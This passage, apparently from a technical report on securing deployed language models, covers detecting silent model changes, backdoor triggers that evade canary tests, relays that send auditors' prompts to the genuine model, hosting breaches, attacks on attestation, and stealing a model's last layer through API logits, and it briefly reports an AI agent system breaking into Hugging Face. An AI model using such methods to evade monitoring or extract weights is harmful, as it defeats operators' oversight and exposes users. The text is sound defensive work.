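The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They raised an alarm only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two companies didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

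Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by using border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the scores of the two differ by *d*, the engine picks the better one with probability

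1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

With *d* = 0.01, that probability is 50.2 per cent at *T* = 1 but 99.995 per cent at *T* = 0.001. At very low temperatures, a tiny change in the model can turn a nearly even chance into a near certainty. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random short inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for about three-quarters of 131 endpoints.

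Each check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the shares of the answers with those in 50 stored samples per input. It measures the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If an input has two equally likely answers, it will give the same answer all three times in 25 per cent of checks, so this result from one input is weak evidence of a change. The probability that all five inputs do this by chance is about one in a thousand.

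| Method | Statistic | Data per check | Smallest change tested and detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the same seed | Average *δ* | 300 to 5,000 tokens | KV cache stored in 8 bits | Up to 1% |
| Model Equality Testing | MMD | 250 queries | 42 steps of fine-tuning, over half the time | 5% in simulations, 1% in the live audit |
| Choice prompts | Combined χ² | 250 queries | Swap within a model family | 5% |
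| Log-probability tracking | Mean gap *S* | 10 queries | One step of fine-tuning | Depends on the threshold; unknown in live use |
| Border inputs | Total variation distance | 15 queries | One step of fine-tuning | Depends on the threshold; unknown in live use |

The two most sensitive outside methods look better in this table than they would in daily use. Their results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. For border inputs, the AUC is 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.9 would catch only about 30 per cent of changes at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

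In live use, the border-input researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected one Mistral model to another. Waiting four days removes many false alarms but is far too long if the cause is an attack.

### How many samples a canary prompt needs

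A canary prompt is a fixed question that somebody sends regularly to see whether the answers change. Suppose the approved model answers "A" 60 per cent of the time (*p*₀) and an altered one 50 per cent (*p*₁). The number of samples needed to tell them apart is

*n* = [ *z*₁ · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for a power of 80 per cent, *z*₂ is 0.84. This gives (0.96 + 0.42)² / 0.01, or about 190 samples, if the operator already knows the 60 per cent precisely from a long run of the approved model. Someone who has to estimate both rates needs about 390 samples from each model.

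The choice of prompt matters more than the number of samples. Small shifts take many samples to detect because the difference is squared in the denominator. Detecting a fall from 60 to 59 per cent takes about 19,000 samples. Detecting a border input's collapse from an even split to a single answer takes only six, because six fair coin tosses all match just 3 per cent of the time.

A monitoring system that tests 100 prompts every hour runs 876,000 tests a year. The table shows how this affects false alarms, and how many samples each prompt then needs to detect the fall from 60 to 50 per cent with 80 per cent power.

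| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms in total | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 a day | 190 |
| 0.05% | 1.2 a day | 450 |
| 0.0001% | About one a year | 790 |

If the prompts are independent, testing at the 5 per cent level gives only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through an hour without a false alarm, so staff would soon ignore the system. Taking about four times as many samples reduces false alarms from 120 a day to one a year, but requires 79,000 requests an hour. Fewer requests are needed if the 5 per cent test is run first and only the five or so prompts that fail it are repeated, with fresh samples and a strict threshold. The first stage will miss some real changes, but the next hour's test may catch those that last.

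Stricter thresholds don't stop a test from flagging harmless differences. If a new type of GPU reduces how often the model gives a particular answer from 60 to 59 per cent, a large enough sample will reveal the change. The operator needs a separate baseline for each approved combination of hardware and software, and has to decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

### Three faults at Anthropic

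Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. It shows how long an unintended change can last at a company with extensive tests.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

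The second came from a wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third also dates from 25 or 26 August. Engineers had rewritten the code that picks tokens and removed an old workaround they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

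Users noticed the damage before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August, but at first the company couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

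Part of the delay came from how few requests were misrouted. Suppose misrouting changed the frequency of a canary answer by ten percentage points. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall frequency would change by 0.08 points, and a test through the public endpoint would need about three million samples to detect it. The same test sent directly to an affected server would need 190. Only the operator can choose the server and so easily find a fault that affects a small part of the fleet. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so an outside tester who reached an unaffected server could keep getting normal answers.

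### Finding the cause of a change

None of these tests can show whether a change was deliberate. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developers blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, but from outside all three looked like the same kind of change.

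To find the cause, an operator can first check whether the answers to the fixed canary prompts have changed. If they haven't, but ratings and complaints have, the most likely cause is a change in who uses the product or what they ask. If the answers have changed, the operator compares the time of the change with the log of releases and settings, then tests the servers one by one. A fault is usually tied to a particular software version, type of hardware or route. Finally, the operator checks the weights in memory against the approved fingerprints and reruns the prompts on a clean machine.

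| Cause | Answers to fixed prompts | Weights in memory | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in users | Same as before | Match | No relevant change |
| Planned update | Change as the rollout proceeds | Match the new checkpoint | An approved release |
| Software or routing fault | Change on some servers or requests | Match | Often an approved change shortly before |
| Attack on the weights | Change widely, or only for chosen prompts | Don't match | No approval |
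| Attack on the prompt, settings or code | Change wherever the attacker had access | Match | No approval, or one from a misused account |

The last two rows are uncertain. A mismatch in the weights may be an accident, because memory can fail by chance. The count of corrected memory errors helps the operator judge whether this happened. An insider can also disguise sabotage as a mistaken setting. The operator should treat an unapproved change as an attack until someone finds an innocent explanation.

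The table leaves out poisoned feedback, because a poisoned checkpoint that has passed the gate is the approved model.

### Triggers that no test contains

Canary prompts, like the replayed conversations in a release gate, are very unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a five-token trigger could be any of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ sequences.

The sensitive methods may detect a changed model even without the trigger, because ordinary fine-tuning also shifts answers to unrelated prompts. But an attacker who controls the serving process could avoid leaving such traces by using the approved weights for normal requests and other weights only when the trigger appears. The two systems would then be identical on every input without the trigger, so no number of samples from those inputs could distinguish them.

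An attacker who recognises the test prompts doesn't need a trigger. Miao and colleagues warn that a relay could send suspected test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that tunes an updated model to reproduce the old answers to questions auditors are known to ask. A test prompt that consists of a single letter and is sent every hour is easy to spot. Varied prompts that resemble ordinary traffic are harder to recognise, but they are less sensitive and cost more than the best test prompts.

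Replay has an advantage here because it uses real traffic, which includes the trigger whenever the attacker uses it. An operator that replays a random 1 per cent of requests has a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one triggered answer by the time the attacker has used the trigger 300 times. The operator has to look for very large gaps in single answers, since an average over thousands of tokens could hide such a gap. Replay can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved checkpoint, because the reference gives the same harmful answer.

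## Separating customers on shared servers and responding to a breach

Copying a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so the tests that detect an altered model can't detect theft. The operator has to prevent theft by giving customers and suppliers access only to what they need, and depends on records of who read what to discover any theft that occurs.

### What customers share

Hosting companies save money by running several tenants on the same equipment. Each shared part can fail in its own way.

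| Shared part | Typical failure | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Host computer | A program escapes from its container or virtual machine | The serving process's memory and the checkpoint on disk |
| GPU | A program reads leftover memory or corrupts the page tables | Weights in GPU memory |
| Internal network | A machine accepts commands or memory reads from any neighbour | Weights in transit, or copies made through management commands |
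| Storage | A key opens more folders than its holder needs | Checkpoints, adapters and training data |
| Caches | The engine confuses two customers' entries | Other customers' text and answers, but rarely weights |
| Staff credentials | Someone steals or misuses one | Whatever that employee or program can reach, often for many customers |

Separating customers in one part of a shared system does little to protect the other parts. A dedicated GPU does not protect a customer's model from a thief with a key to the storage where the host keeps everyone's checkpoints. Models in use are also easier targets than models in training. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a deployed checkpoint stays unchanged for long periods on many rented machines, so an attacker who can read only fragments can return for more and combine them.

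Isolation can also fail without an attacker. In September 2025, Google discovered that its Vertex AI service had sent some answers to the wrong customers. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) attributes this to a technical fault that affected streamed answers from certain third-party models.

Many operators don't check who is calling their AI endpoints. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed endpoints, of which only 2 per cent, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate. The count doesn't show how many of these servers hold a private model, and some owners may have left a public one open on purpose. But on a server with the SGLang flaws of July 2026, a stranger could copy the weights if no key was set. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who break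 into exposed AI gateways to steal the credentials stored there.

### One customer's cache in another's answer

CVE-2025-25183, a flaw that vLLM's developers disclosed in February 2025, could have let one user's stored state alter another user's answer. vLLM finds reusable cache blocks by their hashes, and at the time it computed these with Python's built-in hash function. If two different texts have the same hash, vLLM reuses one text's cached keys and values for the other.

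Collisions almost never happen by accident. The function has about 2⁶⁴ possible results, so among a million blocks the chance of any collision is about 10¹² / 2⁶⁵, or one in 37 million. But the function isn't designed to resist a deliberate search for collisions. Such a search used to be impractical because the starting value, the hash of Python's empty object `None`, normally differed each time the program started. Python 3.12 made that value a constant, so an attacker could do the search in advance on another computer.

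The attacker would need to know how the victim's prompt begins, which is realistic if an application gives every user the same system prompt. The attacker would then find a colliding text and send it before the victim sends their request. Until the engine discards the block, the model would process the victim's request as if it began with the attacker's text. This would give the attacker more influence than the bug that Zhao and colleagues tested, which produced wrong answers that nobody could choose. However, the attacker's text must produce a collision, which limits what it can contain.

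The developers rated the flaw as low severity and fixed it in version 0.7.2 by making the starting value unpredictable again. vLLM has since added SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows how to find collisions. vLLM also accepts a cache salt, a value it mixes into the first block's hash. Each hash depends on the one before, so giving each customer a different secret salt separates their entire caches.

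Separate caches use more memory because customers can no longer share the cache for a common opening. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token's keys and values take up 128 KB at two bytes per number, so a 2,000-token system prompt takes about 262 MB. Storing it separately for 100 customers takes about 26 GB, more than the model itself. An operator could share the cache for a fixed, public system prompt and salt everything after it, but the engine would have to support a salt that starts partway through the input.

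### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. Two intrusions in October 2026 exposed several customers' data. The timeline below follows David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) and Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone has misused its internal credentials to read customers' stored API keys and tokens |
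| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Uber cuts its data connections after a warning from its supplier |
| 23 October | Attackers break into a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines |
| 24 October | The intruder reaches those machines and runs a program on them |
| 29 October | Cursor's extension marketplace delivers a malicious copy of a coding tool |
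| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers have accessed a small set of its data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that this may include customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks discloses the second intrusion and a wider loss of data |

Fireworks first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later it reported that, for a limited set of accounts, the losses included secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. A host's early statement that it has found no evidence is therefore a poor reason for a customer to stop investigating.

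Press accounts disagree about when the weights were taken. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, links them to the first intrusion, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links them to the second. "Incomplete" could also mean either a copy that lacks some of the model's layers, which won't run, or a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which may work quite well.

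The thieves probably wanted access to models more than the models themselves. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated group, and that Fireworks linked the attacks to LLMjacking, in which criminals use or resell a victim's access to language models. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month. One of them, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

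An attacker who obtains one key can use it to reach other systems, as happened at Cursor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions from a shared storage bucket. Cursor had permission to train models on these records, so this was runtime leakage of the data behind a model's updates. A few records still contained passwords or keys, which the attacker used to enter other tools at Cursor. The attacker found another credential in those tools and used it to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace's cache. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

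The key gave read-only access to the bucket. If it had also given write access, the attacker could have added poisoned examples to data meant for training, without opening an account or casting a vote.

Notion lost chat transcripts from less than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces. KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, but Notion found that the endpoints it used had kept some. Fireworks says that its inference service keeps no data by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Notion used Fireworks for classification jobs as well as ordinary inference, so the two companies may be describing different services. A customer can't verify a promise of deletion from outside, so it is safer to remove names and secrets before sending anything.

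### What a stolen credential gets past

An intruder with stolen credentials can bypass many technical defences. They can use a valid key to decrypt a checkpoint in encrypted storage, or an administrator's key to control a fully patched server. Uber says the intruder in its breach triggered no alerts because they were using its supplier's valid credentials.

Responding quickly also matters. Read and McCarthy traced two companies' stolen keys to one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both with a single request to a language model, then kept checking that they still worked. In one case, heavy use began four days later and reached about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before the key was disabled.

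A key that expires after an hour would have prevented the heavy use but not the first test. For weights, an hour is far too long, since a thief can copy a 16 GB model over a fast connection in seconds. A better protection is to accept a key only from the network addresses where its holder works, so that a thief elsewhere can't use it. After the attack, Cursor extended such limits across its suppliers where their systems allowed it. These limits don't help if the thief works from the supplier's own machines, as in the second Fireworks intrusion. The key should also give access only to the files the supplier needs, and the owner should require a second person's approval before anyone can download a full checkpoint.

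### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the people who run the computer. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

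*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a common arrangement. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine on the main processor, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the links between them. For a model's owner, the important part is attestation, which lets a remote computer check what is running before it hands over any secrets:

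1. The owner encrypts the checkpoint and keeps the key.
2. The server starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code it loads.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the GPU produces its own signed report.
4. The owner checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the approved program.
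5. If everything matches, the owner sends the decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.

If the hardware's keys are safe, attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is free of flaws or that nobody has taken control of it since.

NEAR AI runs open models and offers a confidential mode meant to hide requests even from its own staff. The company reports that on 8 November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server and could have observed the requests it was processing, including confidential ones. From that server, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also accessed data from 18 agents, which ran outside the protected environment.

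The encryption could not have helped, because a serving engine has to decrypt a request to answer it, and code running inside the engine can read whatever the engine can. Attestation would not have detected the attack either, because it measured the program when it started. The approved program already contained the flaw, so the measurement was correct, and taking over the program later would not have changed it. The same intrusion at a company with a secret model could have exposed the decrypted weights.

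NEAR AI publishes the code of its confidential system so that outsiders can verify what is running. This helps researchers find flaws, but users who checked before 8 November would have confirmed that they were talking to the vulnerable version. As soon as somebody finds a serious flaw in a version, the owner should withdraw approval of its measurement so that no server running it can obtain the decryption key again. Servers that already have the key need to be restarted immediately with the corrected program.

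### Attacks on the attestation keys

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat attestation cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's main memory and its socket and records the encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000 for such equipment.

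The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. The processor turns a piece of data *P* at memory address *a* into

*C* = *E*_K(*a*, *P*)

where *K* is a secret key. Whenever the same data returns to the same address, the same encrypted value *C* appears. An observer can't read *P*, but can see that it has come back.

That is enough to recover a signing key. To sign, a program splits a secret number into short pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. If each piece is four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the program filled the table, then matched each later lookup to one of them. Each match revealed one piece of the secret number, and they recovered the key from one signature.

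Researchers took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system classed as fully up to date, and could then sign false attestation reports on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different machine. A model owner who trusted these reports would send the key that decrypts the model's weights to an ordinary computer controlled by the attacker. The attacker could then get the weights without reading the protected GPU's memory.

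*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a related attack, Battering RAM, which uses a device to make several memory addresses point to the same physical location. The paper says Intel's older protection for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, that design supported only 512 MB of protected memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version. A 16 GB model wouldn't have fitted. To support more memory, the server chips also gave up protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old encrypted data back. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists replay detection among the properties it relies on, so specialists differ on what this hardware guarantees.

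The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that no software update could change the encryption in existing processors. This position is defensible for customers who trust the data centre's staff and worry about other tenants, but many customers use confidential computing because they don't trust whoever runs the machine.

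Chuang and colleagues recommend that owners verify where a processor is, or send secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Either check stops a hobbyist with a server at home. But both require owners to trust the data centre again, so confidential computing then protects only against remote attackers and neighbouring tenants.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs only software, not physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then read the secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys. A location check can't detect this attack, because the machine may be in the right building. Owners who rely on attestation should therefore reject processor models with a known flaw of this kind, even if their attestation reports show that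 all updates are installed.

### Hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, from June 2026, is a software defence against a different attacker. Jain and colleagues assume that the model's owner controls the virtual machine and its software is sound. The attacker is outside the virtual machine and obtains the raw contents of GPU memory through another host, a neighbouring GPU or a device attached to the hardware.

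NVIDIA's confidential mode controls who may read GPU memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, Jain and colleagues explain, so someone who bypasses that control finds plain weights. In an ordinary server they are also in order. PyTorch and vLLM place each model in large, continuous regions, from which an attacker can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM breaks up this order in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order.
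- It scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across physical memory and moves them again from time to time.
- It fills idle capacity on the link between processor and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows an attacker who copies memory through that link.

The engine keeps a private map of the pages, so reshuffling them doesn't change its calculations. In Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the share of the model in continuous physical memory fell from 91 to 2 per cent. Each reshuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds in the configurations tested, and the researchers measured no noticeable slowdown with one reshuffle per 1,000 steps of inference. They put the added delay from confidential computing at 10 to 20 per cent, though *πCreds* (2026) reports that it slows many language-model workloads very little, because most of the delay comes from moving data between processor and GPU.

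To test CloakLM, the researchers dumped GPU memory and tried different orders of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time, because 64 MB is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

But the contents of the pages give an attacker clues to their order, because each page still holds about a million readable weights. If the stolen model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker could match each page to the most similar part of the public model, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. For a 16 GB model, comparing about 8,000 pages with 8,000 others takes 64 million comparisons, which is a small job for one computer. A model trained from scratch has no public version to compare against, so it should be much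 harder to reassemble.

Jain and colleagues aim to make attacks harder, and their threat model excludes anyone who controls the host or can read the page map. The NEAR AI intruder, who ran code inside the serving engine, could have read the weights in their proper order. CloakLM adds little enough overhead to be practical on a rented server, but it isn't a substitute for encryption or access control.

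### Responding to suspected theft

The operator should first stop data from leaving. Blocking outgoing connections from the machines that hold weights, except the route that carries answers to customers, may interrupt the copying of weights. If the answers might be carrying stolen data, the operator has to take the service offline too.

The next step is to revoke credentials, ideally within minutes and by a different member of staff, so that neither task waits for the other. These must include every key the compromised machine could read, as well as the one known to have been misused. Cursor started with the riskiest credentials and later replaced all those in use on its internal systems, even where it had no evidence of exposure. NEAR AI revoked all sessions and administrative credentials when it detected its intruder, and it took the affected chat service offline.

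The operator should save the evidence before restarting anything, because a restart erases GPU memory and any malicious code that exists only in memory. Cutting a server off from the network while leaving it switched on stops the leak and keeps that evidence. Logs should go to storage that the compromised accounts can't reach.

Customers of a breached host should also secure their own copy of their data and the access records before asking for deletion. Notion disconnected from Fireworks within a day of the first warning and deleted its data there on 4 November. Two days later, it learned that customers' data might be involved and had to rely on a copy of the affected dataset that Fireworks provided.

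After closing the leak, the operator can work out what was taken. Access logs show who read the checkpoint files, and network records show how much data left each machine. If 3 GB left a server that held a 16 GB model, the thief probably doesn't have a complete copy, but that figure could mislead the investigator if the thief compressed the files or took only an adapter. If the intruder could edit the logs, the lack of an entry is weak evidence that nothing was taken.

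An attacker who could read a model's weights may also have been able to change them, so a model host owes its users a check for tampering as well as theft. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company checked for both after an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure in July, and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. An operator can compare weights and adapters with their approved fingerprints, rebuild the servers from clean software, and go back to a clean checkpoint if the model was poisoned.

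A model's owner can't disable stolen weights the way they could a stolen password. The thief can run the model without the owner's usage limits, content filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune away its refusals. The owner therefore has to judge how others could misuse the model and warn the people who would have to deal with it.

### What the law requires operators to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition includes unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. A developer may therefore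 not have to report a theft as a critical safety incident if it has not yet led to death or injury.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Outsiders can then compare a company's promises with what becomes known after a breach, even one the company didn't have to report.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes such a risk when more than 10²⁵ operations are used to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention weights. Companies that sign the accompanying code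 of practice agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the exfiltration of its weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

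If conversations or feedback logs leak, EU data protection law also applies. The company responsible for the personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the authorities.

The AI rules place these duties mainly on the model's developer, but a developer whose weights are stolen from a hosting company can't report the theft until the host discloses it. Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days after the second intrusion, and learned four days later that customers' data might be involved. A developer that rents servers should therefore set a notification deadline in the contract, such as 24 hours after the host first suspects a breach, and require the host to provide its access logs with the notice.

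## Limiting what ordinary queries reveal

A customer who only sends requests can learn something about a model's weights, because the model calculates every answer from them. So far, such queries have exposed at most one layer of a commercial language model, through an API feature that most companies have since withdrawn. A model that keeps learning may also reveal other users' data that it trained on to someone who compares its answers before and after an update.

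### The algebra of the last layer

The last layer of a language model turns a fairly short list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *W* is the layer's matrix of weights, the list of scores is

*z* = *Wh*

In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, *W* has 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Every list of scores the model can produce is a sum of multiples of those 4,096 columns.

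Somebody can find the model's width, the length of its hidden vector, by collecting its scores for 5,000 different prompts. The first 4,096 lists of scores are normally independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Every later list must be a sum of multiples of those 4,096. The rank of the collection, which is the largest number of independent lists in it, therefore rises with each prompt until it stops at 4,096, the model's width. The width gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

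Because of rounding errors, researchers in practice use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a model with a width of 4,096, the values fall sharply after the 4,096th. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open models. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

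The same lists also reveal *W*, up to a linear change of basis. For any invertible matrix *G*,

(*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*

In the simplest example, doubling every number in *W* and halving every number in *h* leaves the scores unchanged. The attacker recovers *WG* without learning *G*, and more queries of the same kind don't reveal *G*.

### The demonstrations of 2024

Commercial APIs didn't return raw scores, but many returned log probabilities for the likeliest tokens. The log probability of token *i* is

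log *pᵢ* = *zᵢ* − log Σ*ⱼ* *e*^(*zⱼ*)

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting one token's log probability from another's gives the exact difference between their scores. Many APIs also let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, a feature called logit bias. A customer could use it to bring any token into the visible group and then subtract the known adjustment. With five visible tokens, recovering a full list of 100,000 scores took about 25,000 requests.

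Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
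| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers withheld the last two widths at OpenAI's request. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most commercial providers now return at most the log probability of each generated token and no longer accept score adjustments, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

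The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Meta's original LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it holds about 2 per cent of the weights in the 7-billion-weight version and 0.4 per cent in the 65-billion-weight one. The share is larger in small models. OpenAI hasn't published the size of ada, but if it has about 350 million weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as outsiders generally assume, the last layer holds about 15 per cent of its weights. That is probably the largest share of a commercial language model that anyone has reported recovering through its API. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer on its own.

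### Attempts to go further

Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the lists of scores lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would reveal more of the last layer by narrowing the unknown *G* to a rotation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta calculate that this would require about 8.4 million lists of scores for a model of width 4,096, compared with 4,096 lists for the simpler attack. At 2025 prices, the queries would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. They estimate from small tests that fitting the ellipsoid for the larger model would then take thousands of years on 64 processors.

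Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that no technique can recover the exact weights of a model's lower layers from its outputs, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any answer. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because a thief doesn't need weights that never affect an answer. The toy model's inputs also varied in only eight dimensions, and inputs that varied in more dimensions would leave fewer weights free to change.

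This month, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reported the strongest result on lower layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, they recovered all the effective weights of one transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. Recovering the largest block, which had 1,049,088 weights, took fewer than one query for every two weights. With the coarsest number format they tested, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8 per cent.

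This experiment shows that a block's weights can be recovered in principle, but the attacker could feed any numbers directly into the block and read its entire output vector. A text API doesn't give customers that access. They can only send tokens, and they see the result after all the blocks have processed them. The blocks in the experiment were also synthetic.

**Tokens without probabilities.** An operator that hides probabilities but lets customers adjust token scores still leaks those scores. A customer can raise one token's score until it overtakes another's, and the size of the increase reveals the gap between them. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needed about 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned five log probabilities.

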